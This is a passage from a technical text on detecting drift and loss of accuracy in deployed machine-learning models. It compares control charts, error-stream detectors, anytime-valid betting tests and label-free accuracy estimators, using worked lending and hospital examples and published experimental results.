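A CUSUM can also allow for the mix of cases. In the chest X-ray study described earlier, Luis and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how often the AI would report each finding in a patient of a given age and sex. To look for over-reporting, they compared the hypothesis that the odds of a positive output were normal with the hypothesis that they had doubled. If p is the normal probability for a patient, a positive output adds ln(2/(1+p)) to the sum and a negative output adds ln(1/(1+p)), which lowers the sum. So a positive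 output adds 0.60 when the patient's normal probability is 10%, but only 0.29 when it is 50%.

To set the limits, Luis and colleagues simulated 5,000 stable runs for each finding and chose a false alarm rate of about 5%. They detected few shifts, and some of those may be chance. An application with 20 findings would need 40 charts, two per finding, one for each direction, and at 5% each, about two would give a false alarm. The charts also didn't use outcomes, so a real shift could have been a change in the patients' health that the AI detected correctly.

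### Detectors for streams of errors

Some detectors track a model's errors directly. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) calculates the error rate p_t over all cases so far and its standard deviation, s_t = √(p_t(1 − p_t)/t). It stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p_t + s_t was lowest, and then applies two limits:

Warning: p_t + s_t ≥ p_min + 2·s_min

Alarm: p_t + s_t ≥ p_min + 3·s_min

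After a warning, the software starts to save new cases so that the operator can retrain the model on them if an alarm follows.

For the lender, an error is an approved borrower who defaults. After 7,000 loans with a default rate of 4%, s_t is 0.23 percentage points and the alarm limit is 4.70%. If the default rate then doubles to 8%, and defaults occur at exactly the expected rate, DDM needs about 930 more loans to raise an alarm. After 84,000 loans at the 4% rate, it needs about 2,900, because the error rate is calculated over the whole history and changes more slowly as that history grows. The three-standard-deviation rule gives less protection against false alarms than it seems to, because DDM applies it after every case.

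ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, deals with the long history by shortening it. It keeps a window of recent values and compares the averages of the older and newer parts for many ways of splitting the window in two. If some split gives a large enough difference, ADWIN drops the older part and reports a change. Otherwise the window grows. In its simplest version, for values between 0 and 1, the difference has to exceed

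ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their sum and δ is the permitted false alarm rate. With δ at 5% and 500 cases in each part, the averages must differ by 15 percentage points. With 5,000 in each, 5 points are enough.

DDM needs outcomes because it counts errors. ADWIN and the control charts work on any stream of numbers, so they need outcomes only when used to track errors. A lender can run ADWIN on its scores today and on loan defaults a year later.

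*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) compared PITMonitor, a new method, with seven detectors from an open-source library at their default settings. The test used 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it. All the detectors received the outcomes. In the first scenario, the change was abrupt and affected all inputs, while in the second it started in a small region of the inputs and spread. The table shows four of the detectors.

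| Detector | False alarms before the change | Abrupt change: detected, delay | Spreading change: detected, delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1%, 27 cases | 99.1%, 115 cases |
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2%, 77 cases | 96.2%, 1,919 cases |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8%, 405 cases | 22.0%, 2,050 cases |
| Page-Hinkley | 99.6% | 0.4%, 1 case | 0.4%, 70 cases |

The Page-Hinkley test is a variant of CUSUM, so its result is evidence against using default settings on unfamiliar data, but little evidence about CUSUM itself. Each detector stopped at its first alarm, so a false alarm prevented it from detecting the later change in that stream. DDM was also at a disadvantage because it needs predictions marked right or wrong, and Farran counted any prediction with an above-median error as wrong, which made the error rate about 50% even before the change.

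ADWIN did best, but Farran points out that its guarantee covers only a single window. The number of comparisons grows with the stream, and the probability of a false alarm somewhere in it has no fixed limit. The 0.9% figure applies to 2,500 cases of one simulated dataset.

### Betting that something has changed

Anytime-valid tests keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, however long the monitoring lasts and however often someone checks the result.

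Conformal test martingales work like a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. For each new case, the software calculates the gap between prediction and outcome. The conformal p-value is the share of all gaps so far, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new one. If there are 99 earlier gaps and 9 of them are larger, the p-value is about 0.1. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, provided ties are broken at random.

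A simple bet on small p-values, and so on growing errors, multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p. A p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 by 0.6. If p is uniform, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. A process whose expected next value equals its current value is a martingale. Ville's inequality says that if it starts at 1 and never falls below 0, then

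P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

The lender can therefore raise an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 and keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%. If the probability of reaching 20 were 6%, a gambler who stopped there would have an expected wealth of at least 0.06 × 20 = 1.2, but no stopping rule can make a fair game profitable. The 5% limit holds even if the lender checks the wealth after every case, because the inequality covers every possible moment to stop.

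In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated recalculating an ordinary 90% confidence bound as data arrived. The bound was wrong about 10% of the time at any one sample size, but the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above 10%. With a bound based on betting, that share stayed within 10%. They also tried dividing the permitted error among all future tests, in proportion to 1/i² for test i. If the total is 5%, the first test gets 3% and the thirtieth gets 0.003%. This method is valid but wastes statistical power, because successive tests share most of their data.

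The simple bet above takes longer to detect a change the longer the system has been working well. While nothing is wrong, the average wealth stays at 1, but the typical wealth shrinks by about 4.4% per case. Suppose that after a change all p-values are between 0 and 0.5. If the change happens at the start, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 14 cases. If it happens after 1,000 good cases, detection takes about 220 cases because the gambler first has to recover the earlier losses.

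Farran solves this by dividing the initial wealth among bets that start at each possible time. The bet that starts at case 1,000 gets about a millionth of the wealth and has to grow it by a factor of 20 million, but with the same multiplier that takes only about 78 cases. PITMonitor also learns how to bet from past p-values. It monitors calibration, so it can detect that a model has become overconfident even if the model's errors haven't grown. It also raises an alarm if calibration improves, so someone has to look at the data to tell whether calibration got better or worse.

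An operator that can accept an occasional false alarm can instead start a new test at every case and raise an alarm as soon as any of these tests does. If each test has a false alarm probability of at most δ, the average run length is at least 1/δ. This guarantee is weaker, but it suits a system that will run for years, because the operator will investigate each alarm and start again anyway.

### Testing only for harm

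An exchangeability test detects any change in the errors, including an improvement. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead test whether the model's risk, its average loss per case, has risen by more than a tolerance ε:

alarm if L_t > U₀ + ε

U₀ is an upper confidence bound on the original risk, calculated from a sample with known outcomes. L_t is a lower confidence bound on the risk since deployment, and it stays valid however often the operator recalculates it. The loss must have a fixed maximum, as classification error and the Brier score do. Outcomes may arrive late and in batches. The distribution may keep changing, provided the cases are independent.

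In one simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas used 1,000 cases to estimate the original error rate to within about 2.5 percentage points, and they set a tolerance of 5 points. An alarm therefore required a lower bound on the current error rate at least 7.5 points above the original estimate. When they made the data drift in steps of 200 cases, the test consistently detected the harmful rise in risk.

They also trained a network on clean handwritten digits and fed it distorted ones in batches of 50, with a tolerance of 10 points. Only moving the digits consistently triggered the alarm, although blurring them or drawing a zigzag across them looks worse to a person. In a second experiment, a model gave each colour photograph a set of possible labels, meant to include the right one 90% of the time. Of three levels of artificial fog, only the densest consistently reduced this rate by more than the tolerance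 of 5 points. A two-sample test might well have flagged all these distortions.

When the distribution keeps changing, the test uses the average risk since deployment, which reacts slowly to late faults. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 10,000 cases and then jumps to 30%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the average takes another 3,333 cases to pass 15%, even if the lender knows every risk exactly. Starting a new test at every case avoids this. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proposes a related change detector whose expected delay shrinks as the rise in loss grows. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends the original test to systems where the operator learns only a few outcomes.

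*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses betting but is designed to ignore harmless covariate shift. If young applicants become three times as common, WATCH gives earlier young applicants three times the weight when it calculates the p-values. It estimates these weights with a classifier trained to distinguish earlier applicants from new ones. The wealth then grows only if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed or the weights are wrong, for example because the training data contained almost nobody like the new applicants. A second martingale monitors the inputs alone and determines when the reweighting begins.

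Comparing the two martingales suggests a cause. If only the input martingale grows large, the shift is probably harmless, while if only the main one does, concept drift is likely. Prinster and colleagues interpret alarms from both as a covariate shift too extreme to correct. But concept drift combined with a mild change in the inputs could also set off both alarms, so the lender would still have to investigate.

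A weighted martingale was compared with an ordinary one on data from an American survey of medical spending. After 500 cases, the test introduced a covariate shift that left the model's prediction intervals still meeting their target of covering 90% of outcomes. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm anyway, and the weighted one did not. A second test introduced harmful concept drift into three datasets and measured the average delay before an alarm, in cases, over 200 runs.

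| Dataset | WATCH, at most 1% risk of ever a false alarm | Podkopaev and Ramdas, same guarantee | WATCH, run length 20,000 | Podkopaev and Ramdas, same run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 115.8 | 536.6 | 102.1 | 111.3 |
| Bike sharing | 190.0 | 602.5 | 155.6 | 154.3 |
| Superconductors | 173.2 | 802.9 | 142.8 | 192.9 |

Under the stricter guarantee, WATCH was three to five times faster than the Podkopaev and Ramdas test. Under the run-length guarantee, the gap was clear only on the superconductor data, small on medical spending and absent on bike sharing. The comparison set the Podkopaev and Ramdas test's tolerance to zero, which disabled the feature that lets an operator ignore small losses. Ordinary martingales were as fast as the weighted ones, so the benefit of weighting is fewer unnecessary alarms.

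The first four versions of the WATCH paper omitted a necessary condition from its central theorem. The fifth version gives a counterexample to the original theorem with three observations and adds the condition, which the paper's experiments already met.

Two papers from autumn 2026 deal with a flaw in the ordinary conformal p-value. After a change, new cases join the pool used for comparison, so later cases soon look normal. A fixed reference set prevents this but makes the p-values depend on each other. The probability that a new error exceeds all 99 reference errors is 1 in 100. If it does, the probability that the next one also exceeds them rises to 2 in 101, because the first result suggests that the reference errors are rather low. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) uses these exact probabilities to set fair odds for each bet. *Monitoring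 for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes an earlier method, which subtracts a penalty for the uncertainty in the reference set, and argues that the earlier method's betting strategy is poorly suited to late changes.

### Dependence and seasons

Most of these guarantees assume that cases are independent or exchangeable, and real streams often violate both assumptions. If half of each day's deviation from normal carries over to the next day, an average over many days has about three times the variance that the usual formula gives, and a test at the 5% level raises a false alarm about 26% of the time. A CUSUM has the same problem because it adds up deviations from consecutive days.

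Anytime-valid tests can also raise frequent false alarms when successive forecasts cover overlapping periods. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, studied models that forecast 96 time steps ahead. Two successive forecasts share 95 of the 96 outcomes they are checked against, so their errors are nearly the same. In a simulation with nothing wrong, a martingale test with a 5% limit on false alarms raised one in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when outcomes were independent, and in 58 or 59 when they overlapped. Using only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee when the simulation measured errors with the true model. On real data such as weather and electricity use, the same spacing cut the share of runs with an alarm from over 60% to 3–4%. But nobody knows how many of those alarms were false, and the spacing discards 95 of every 96 forecasts.

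A lender that recalculates its default rate over the last 12 months every month creates the same overlap, because successive figures share 11 months of loans. It can avoid this without discarding data by plotting each month's loans as a separate group, though a recession can still make neighbouring groups similar.

Han and colleagues found that monitoring a model's errors can also miss a lasting change if the model updates itself from those errors. The updated model adapted within 96 steps, so the change soon stopped showing in its errors, while the errors of a frozen copy stayed high. An operator can keep a frozen copy running just for monitoring.

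Seasonal cycles cause alarms that are statistically correct but useless. If the lender's average score rises from 4.0% to 4.3% every December, the CUSUM gains 0.2 a day and passes its limit within a week. A martingale will also grow, because cases with a seasonal pattern aren't exchangeable. The usual remedy is to forecast each day's figure from the season and the day of the week, and monitor the difference between the forecast and the actual figure. This needs several years of data, because one year isn't enough to tell a seasonal rise from a lasting one.

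*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) describes a more formal method for systems whose model gives probabilities for the next observation given all earlier ones. The test bets directly against those probabilities, so it does not require exchangeable cases or a stable distribution. If the model includes the December rise and its probabilities are right, false alarms stay within the chosen limit. But if the lender has misjudged the size of the rise, the test can raise an alarm about the seasonal model when the credit model is working normally.

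## Can a loss of accuracy be detected before outcomes are known?

The lender in the invented example waits a year to learn whether its predictions were right. Any earlier warning has to come from the inputs and scores, which it has on the day of each decision. Many operators treat drift as that warning, reasoning that if the applicants have changed, the model has probably become less accurate. This works only if accuracy tends to fall when drift increases.

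### Does drift predict lost accuracy?

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used the first wave of COVID-19 as a natural experiment. It covered 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, and a model for detecting 14 findings in them. At each point in time, the study compared 500 recent images with 500 earlier ones, using an MMD test on image features and the model's outputs together. The test detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, with some delay, but the model's AUROC, averaged over the findings, hardly changed.

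A hospital that took these alarms as proof of lost accuracy would have been wrong by that measure. But an average over 14 findings can hide a loss of accuracy on one of them. When the researchers artificially changed the mix of hospital sites, the averaged measures moved by less than 3%, while the F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for individual findings were more sensitive. The outcomes are also uncertain, because software extracted them from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can affect such software too.

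The size of the change in patients did not reliably predict an alarm either. With 4,000 images in each sample, replacing 5% of the current sample with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger the combined test. For patients over 65 it took 30%. For men it took 40%, and with only 500 images in each sample the test never came close to an alarm. Kore and colleagues still recommend monitoring the inputs, because labels are expensive and a hospital can use an alarm to decide when to pay for a new set.

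An October 2026 experiment in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) tested drift detection on changes that could not affect a model's outputs. It used two public X-ray models, neural networks that turn each image into a list of 1,024 features h and then calculate their outputs as z = Wh + b, where W and b are fixed. A change δ in the features leaves the outputs the same if Wδ = 0. For instance, if an output is the sum of two features, adding 5 to one and subtracting 5 from the other leaves it unchanged. The experiment applied changes of this kind, in three sizes, to the features of both models. An MMD test on the features raised an alarm in all six cases. The same test on five of the outputs raised none, and the Brier score changed by less than a billionth.

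They also altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring, rotating or darkening them. The feature test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. To find out whether a larger signal meant more damage, they fitted simple prediction rules to nine of the ten types of alteration on one model, then used them to predict the rise in the Brier score for the tenth type on the other model. A rule based on the average shift in output probabilities had an average error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for guessing the average damage every time. Rules based on the features did no better than that guess.

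For the loss of AUROC, however, the order was reversed, with a feature-based signal doing best and the shift in probabilities doing worse than guessing. So a drift signal that predicts one kind of harm can be useless for another. Both models were also weak on these images, with AUROCs of 0.733 and 0.714, below the study's minimum of 0.75. Two better models gave the same result for changes not made directly to the outputs. Badea and colleagues also shifted those models' outputs directly. The two larger shifts raised the Brier score and triggered the output test every time, but never triggered the feature test.

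Outside medical imaging, there is less evidence than the confident statements about it suggest. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) write that practitioners rely on drift measures "despite their weak correlation with actual performance loss", and cite two studies. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), by the same four researchers, used focus groups with 37 practitioners in seven organisations. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) used interviews with engineers, who complained that tools for finding anomalies in data flagged too many valid values. Studies like these can show that engineers distrust their alerts, but they don't measure the correlation between drift and accuracy.

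The engineers' distrust can lead them to miss real drops in performance. In *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), which seems to draw on the same interviews, false alarms were the most commonly discussed monitoring problem, and some engineers had silenced alerts that might have warned them of such drops. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, still lists how detected shifts affect the model as an open problem.

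### Why inputs and scores are not enough

Better drift tests can't fully solve this problem. Suppose the lender approves 1,000 loans, each scored at a 5% risk of default, and the borrowers begin to default at a rate of 10%. The applicants look the same as before, so P(X) and the scores have not changed, but P(Y|X) has.

Any alarm rule that works without outcomes is a function A of the inputs x₁, …, xₙ, equal to 1 for an alarm and 0 otherwise. The scores add no information, because the model calculates them from the inputs. If the cases are independent, the probability of an alarm is

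P(alarm) = Σ A(x₁, …, xₙ) · P(x₁) · … · P(xₙ)

where the sum covers every possible batch of inputs. P(Y|X) does not appear in it. If P(X) is the same before and after the change, the probability of an alarm is the same too. A test with a 5% false alarm rate will therefore detect the doubled default rate 5% of the time, and a larger sample doesn't help. The argument also holds for dependent cases, with the joint probability of the batch in place of the product.

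The same fault is obvious once the outcomes arrive, because the lender expected 50 defaults, with a standard deviation of 6.9, and gets about 100. But if it approves 1,000 such loans every month, it will have approved 12,000 before the first month's loans have run for a year, and it should expect about 600 more defaults among them than it planned for.

A drift detector can raise an alarm when the input distribution, P(X), changes, but the change doesn't show how accuracy has changed. A lender can see that new applicants differ from earlier ones without knowing whether they will repay. The same batch of applications could be followed by outcomes that make every prediction right or every prediction wrong. Any estimate of current accuracy without outcomes therefore depends on an assumption about how outcomes relate to inputs, and the lender can't test that assumption until the outcomes are known.

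### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest way to estimate accuracy before outcomes are known is to assume that the model's scores are still calibrated, and to calculate from them how often the model should be right. For example, if a hospital model predicts that a patient will deteriorate whenever the score is above 50%, its predictions for patients scored at 80% should be right about 80% of the time.

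| Patient | Score | Prediction | Probability that the prediction is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | yes | 90% |
| 2 | 70% | yes | 70% |
| 3 | 40% | no | 60% |
| 4 | 20% | no | 80% |
| 5 | 5% | no | 95% |

The expected accuracy is the average of the last column, 79%. The table can also be used to estimate precision and recall. The hospital expects 1.6 of the two flagged patients to deteriorate, so the estimated precision is 80%. It expects 2.25 of all five patients to deteriorate, so the estimated recall is 1.6/2.25, or 71%. If the next five patients have scores of 60%, 55%, 45%, 40% and 10%, the expected accuracy falls to 64%, because their scores are closer to 50% on average.

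Unlike a drift test, this method gives an estimate in units that matter to the hospital, and it isn't affected by input changes that leave the scores the same. But the estimate is calculated from the scores, so it can be wrong if they are. For the lender's 1,000 loans, the method predicts that 95% will be repaid, when the real figure is 90%.

Calibration can also fail under pure covariate shift. Suppose a score of 20% covers two equally common groups of patients whose real risks are 10% and 30%, so the score is correct on average. If the second group grows to 80% of these patients, the average risk rises to 26%, although nobody's individual risk has changed. The score would avoid this error only if it were right for every combination of inputs. In two of Kopanitsa's clinical systems, calibration got worse well before ranking did, so the assumption that scores stay calibrated may be among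 the first things to fail.

Average thresholded confidence, a method that Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed in 2022, doesn't need calibrated scores. It uses past cases with known outcomes to choose a confidence threshold t such that

share of past cases with confidence below t = error rate on past cases

The estimated accuracy on new cases is then the share of them with confidence above t. Suppose a model was right in 8 of 10 past cases, and its confidence, from lowest to highest, was 52%, 58%, 63%, 71%, 76%, 82%, 88%, 91%, 95% and 98%. The model was wrong in two cases, so two cases have to be below the threshold, and t could be 60%. They don't have to be the same two cases. If 3 of the next 10 cases have confidence below 60%, the estimated accuracy is 70%.

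The threshold method helps with models that are consistently overconfident. If a model's confidence is always between 90% and 99% but it is right only 80% of the time, its average confidence overstates its accuracy by at least 10 points. The threshold method instead sets a confidence threshold, t, so that a fifth of the past cases fall below it, and gets 80%. It assumes that the number of cases below t will keep matching the number of errors.

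Some data faults make both methods overestimate accuracy. If a faulty feed records everyone's debts as zero, risky applicants look safe and the scores move towards zero. The model then appears more certain, so the estimated accuracy rises while the real accuracy falls.

### Reproducing the change on old data

Another approach is to reweight old cases, whose outcomes are known, to match the current ones, and measure the model's performance on them. If the inputs had the distribution p(x) in the past and have q(x) now, importance weighting gives each old case the weight q(x)/p(x). Suppose the lender's Brier score was 0.100 for borrowers under 25 and 0.035 for everyone else, and the share of young borrowers rises from 10% to 30%. Each old case with a young borrower gets a weight of 3, and every other case gets 7/9. The estimated Brier score rises from 0.0415 to 0.0545. This method requires old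 cases that resemble the new ones, and it assumes that P(Y|X) has not changed.

Leest and colleagues point out that a broken data pipeline can violate this assumption even if people's behavior hasn't changed. Their example is a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If subscribers listen less, more of them will leave. But recorded listening also falls if the software fails to match some subscribers to their listening records and fills in zeros, which doesn't make anyone more likely to leave. Importance weighting treats both declines as a change in the subscribers.

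Optimal transport instead assumes that a fault has changed the recorded inputs but not the people behind them. It pairs new cases with old ones so that the total distance between paired cases is as small as possible, then uses the old outcomes for the new cases. The researchers simulated both problems and measured how far each method's estimate of the F1 score was from the true score.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
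|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Listening records go missing | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well on the problem it assumes but did worse than using no method on the other problem. When both problems occurred, neither method did better than assuming that nothing had changed.

Their own method, counterfactual model testing, uses the pipeline's logs to separate the two causes. Suppose the logs show that the subscriber's age is missing in 60% of current cases. The software deletes the age from a random 60% of the old cases and fills the gap as the live pipeline does. It then weights the old cases to match the current subscribers, using only inputs the fault did not affect. Finally, it runs the model on the altered cases and compares the predictions with the known outcomes.

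To test this, they added faults to real datasets in which the population was also changing. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, in the estimated F1 score when values were missing.

| Method | 12 benchmark datasets | Subscribers leaving | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming no change | 4.81 | 11.21 | 2.90 |
| Importance weighting | 3.99 | 9.87 | 3.45 |
| Optimal transport | 12.22 | 15.71 | 4.22 |
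| Counterfactual testing | 2.63 | 6.84 | 3.39 |

Counterfactual testing had the smallest error on the benchmarks and the streaming data. On loan defaults, assuming no change gave the best estimate of F1, but counterfactual testing estimated accuracy much better (an error of 1.46 points against 6.71). These tests favored the method because the researchers introduced the faults themselves and specified them in the software. In a further test with four simultaneous faults, the errors grew as the researchers specified fewer of them.

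The method can also estimate how much accuracy a repair would recover. The researchers added five faults to a 12-week simulation of the streaming service, in which outcomes arrived after 37 days. In week 6, the software failed to load many subscribers' profiles, but repairing this would have gained little. An error in how the system coded payment types affected the F1 score much more, so repairing the largest visible change first would have been a poor choice. In week 12, restoring outdated listening data to its normal state would even have lowered the F1 score slightly, because recall would have fallen by more than precision rose.

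In week 8, performance fell sharply, but the estimate did not show the fall. The share of subscribers leaving had almost doubled since the week before. The added faults were not the cause, and Leest and colleagues did not establish what was. A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes would produce this kind of error in the estimate, because weighting old cases can't reproduce such a change.

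### Disagreement between models

Many different models can usually fit the same training data about equally well. They give similar answers for cases like those in the data but may differ widely on others. If a lender has never lent to students, one model might rate them as risky because of their low incomes, and another might rate them as safe because they have no debts. Growing disagreement among such models therefore suggests that the deployed model is deciding more cases for which the training data did not determine the answer.

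D3M, short for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring, turns this into an alarm. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, describe three stages:

1. Training: the software trains a neural network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over possible outputs for each case. The average over this distribution gives the deployed model's prediction, and random draws from it act as alternative models.
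2. Calibration: it takes a sample of m past cases that were not used for training and draws K sets of alternative predictions. For each set, it calculates the share of cases in which the alternative differs from the deployed model, and keeps the largest of the K shares. It repeats this for many samples to learn which values are normal.
3. Monitoring: it calculates the same maximum for m current cases and raises an alarm if the result is at or above the 1 − α quantile of the normal values, where α is the permitted false alarm rate.

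Suppose the sample size m is 50, the false-alarm rate α is 10%, and the largest disagreement is below 18% in nine out of ten normal samples. If an alternative model disagrees with the deployed model about 13 of the current 50 patients, the disagreement is 26% and the alarm goes off. Monitoring needs neither outcomes nor the original training data, which helps when privacy rules prevent a hospital from keeping patient records on the device that runs the model.

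Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three public datasets in which the model is known to perform worse after the shift: heart disease records from different hospitals, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 (a newer collection of similar photographs), and tissue slides from hospitals with different staining and imaging. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm with 10, 20 and 50 current cases. D3M's settings kept false alarms on unchanged data below 10%.

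| Method | Heart disease | Photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38%, 25%, 69% | 40%, 45%, 74% | 89%, 93%, 99% |
| Detectron | 24%, 57%, 82% | 37%, 54%, 83% | 97%, 100%, 96% |
| Test on the model's outputs | 13%, 22%, 46% | 7%, 5%, 12% | 16%, 38%, 87% |
| Old-versus-new classifier | 15%, 51%, 98% | 3%, 4%, 4% | 11%, 59%, 59% |

Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, usually performed somewhat better than D3M, but it has to keep the training data and adjust a model during monitoring. On the photographs, both did much better than the drift tests, which barely detected the change. D3M's results on heart disease were erratic. With 20 patients, its detection rate averaged 25% with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points over ten runs, so a hospital could not rely on it with so few cases.

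A drift detector can reach a high detection rate by raising many false alarms. D3M's temperature setting makes the alternative predictions more random, and Nguyen and colleagues note that raising it too far gives perfect detection but also the maximum number of false alarms. They therefore also tested D3M on a drift that did little harm. They trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then ran it on later records in half-year batches. The model's performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. In a second test, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the current data. Performance dropped clearly as the share of older patients grew, and all the methods detected it.

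The guarantees for D3M hold only under assumptions about the shift and about how the true outcomes depend on the inputs. The paper also defines the problem as one in which the inputs have changed. In the earlier mortgage example, where the default rate rose from 5% to 9%, every model trained on the old data would still predict about 5%, so the models would agree even though they were all wrong.

### Predicting errors

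An operator can also train a second model to predict the first one's errors. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues proposed such a monitor in 2024. As Badea and colleagues describe it, the second model estimates how wrong each prediction is likely to be. The operator then uses cases with known outcomes to choose two cut-offs, one above which an error counts as large and one above which an estimate causes the monitor to flag the case. The cut-offs should catch as many large errors as possible while limiting the share of flags that are false alarms. After launch, an anytime-valid test tracks the share of cases that are flagged.

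The error model doesn't have to be accurate for every case. Suppose that at most 20% of flags are false. If the monitor flags 10% of cases in normal operation, at least 8% of all cases have large errors. If it later flags 25%, at least 20% do. The second estimate is reliable only if the share of false flags is still at most 20%, which the operator can't check without new outcomes. Zhang and colleagues object that monitors without outcomes depend on such assumptions about calibration, which are difficult to validate, and that these monitors usually need many cases.

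An error model can be hard to learn, as a trial on X-rays showed. Badea and colleagues trained one on 2,000 images, using the X-ray model's outputs and measures of its uncertainty. It explained only 6% of the variation in errors for one X-ray model and 8% for the other, and its estimates were of little use for predicting damage. The researchers don't count this as evidence against the method, because a better error model might have worked and they did not use the anytime-valid test.

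The proof applies to this method as well as the others. The error model calculates its estimates from inputs and scores, so if those look the same as before, it will flag the same share of cases even if accuracy has fallen.

### Adding a few true outcomes

The proof no longer applies once the operator has some current outcomes. A hospital might ask a radiologist to check one X-ray in 16, for example. It could simply calculate the error rate on the checked images, but a small sample gives an imprecise answer. Prediction-powered risk monitoring, from Zhang and colleagues, improves it with a second model, which supplies a substitute outcome for every case. The estimate of the current risk is

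R̂ = η · S_unchecked + T_checked − η · S_checked

T_checked is the average loss on the checked cases, measured against the true outcomes. S_checked is the average loss on the same cases, measured against the substitute outcomes, and S_unchecked is the average loss on the unchecked cases, also measured against the substitute outcomes. η determines how much the estimate relies on the second model.

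Suppose η is 1 and the true outcomes show errors in 22% of 100 checked X-rays. The second model estimates an error rate of 18% on these X-rays but only 15% on 1,000 unchecked ones, so the checked X-rays are probably more difficult than usual. The combined estimate corrects for this by taking the 15% and adding the 4 points by which the second model underestimated the error rate on the checked X-rays, which gives 15 + (22 − 18) = 19%.

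If the hospital chooses the checked cases at random, S_checked and S_unchecked are equal on average, so they cancel out. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the second model is bad, although a bad model makes it less precise. The table shows the standard error of the estimate with 100 checked and 1,000 unchecked cases. It assumes that the true error rate is 20%, that the second model implies 15%, and that the check and the second model both find an error in 12% of cases.

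| Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|
| True outcomes only | 4.0 points |
| With the second model, η = 1 | 3.5 points |
| With the second model, η = 0.64 | 3.2 points |
| With a second model whose errors are unrelated to the true ones, η = 1 | 5.5 points |

An η of 0.64 is the best choice here, and it makes 100 checked cases as informative as about 156. The best value in general is

η = Cov(true loss, substitute loss) / [(1 + n/N) · Var(substitute loss)]

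for n checked and N unchecked cases. The software estimates it from recent data and lowers η if the second model turns out to be uninformative. It must use only earlier data for this, because otherwise the estimate could become biased.

The alarm rule is Podkopaev and Ramdas's, with the new estimate in place of the simple average. If the average risk since launch never rises by more than the tolerance, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. Here δ_S is the permitted failure rate of the upper bound on the original risk, and δ_T is the permitted failure rate of the lower bound on the risk since launch. This guarantee requires no assumption about the quality of the second model or the kind of drift. However, Zhang and colleagues set δ_S + δ_T at 25% in their experiments, much looser than the usual 5%.

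In those experiments, the monitor received one true outcome and 15 cases without outcomes at each step, so the number of steps before an alarm equals the number of true outcomes the monitor needed.

| Task | Risk passes the limit | Alarm with true outcomes only | Alarm with the second model added | Outcomes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with growing noise | step 600 | step 800 | step 760 | 40 (5%) |
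| The same, with the monitored model as its own second model | not stated | step 790 | step 760 | 30 (4%) |
| Questions to a language model | step 280 | step 530 | step 500 | 30 (6%) |

The reduction in delay is small. Measured from the moment the risk passed the limit, the delay on the photographs fell by a fifth, from 200 steps to 160. The reduction is limited partly because the corrected estimate can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so the bounds have to allow for a wider range of values. A better second model helps more. On the language model task, the average time to an alarm was 509 steps when a small model supplied the substitute outcomes and 450 when GPT-4.1 did. A monitor that used no true outcomes failed to detect the noisy photographs during the experiment.

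The checked cases must also represent the current population. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that keeps checking the same mix of patients after the population has changed. Suppose a model raises false alerts for 8% of men and 20% of women, and the hospital checks 90 men and 10 women each month, finding an overall rate of 9.2%. If women become 90% of its patients, the real rate rises to 18.8%, but the monthly check still gives 9.2%. A drift test on the inputs would show that the sample no longer matches the patients. A lender has a harder problem, since outcomes are missing for everyone it refuses.

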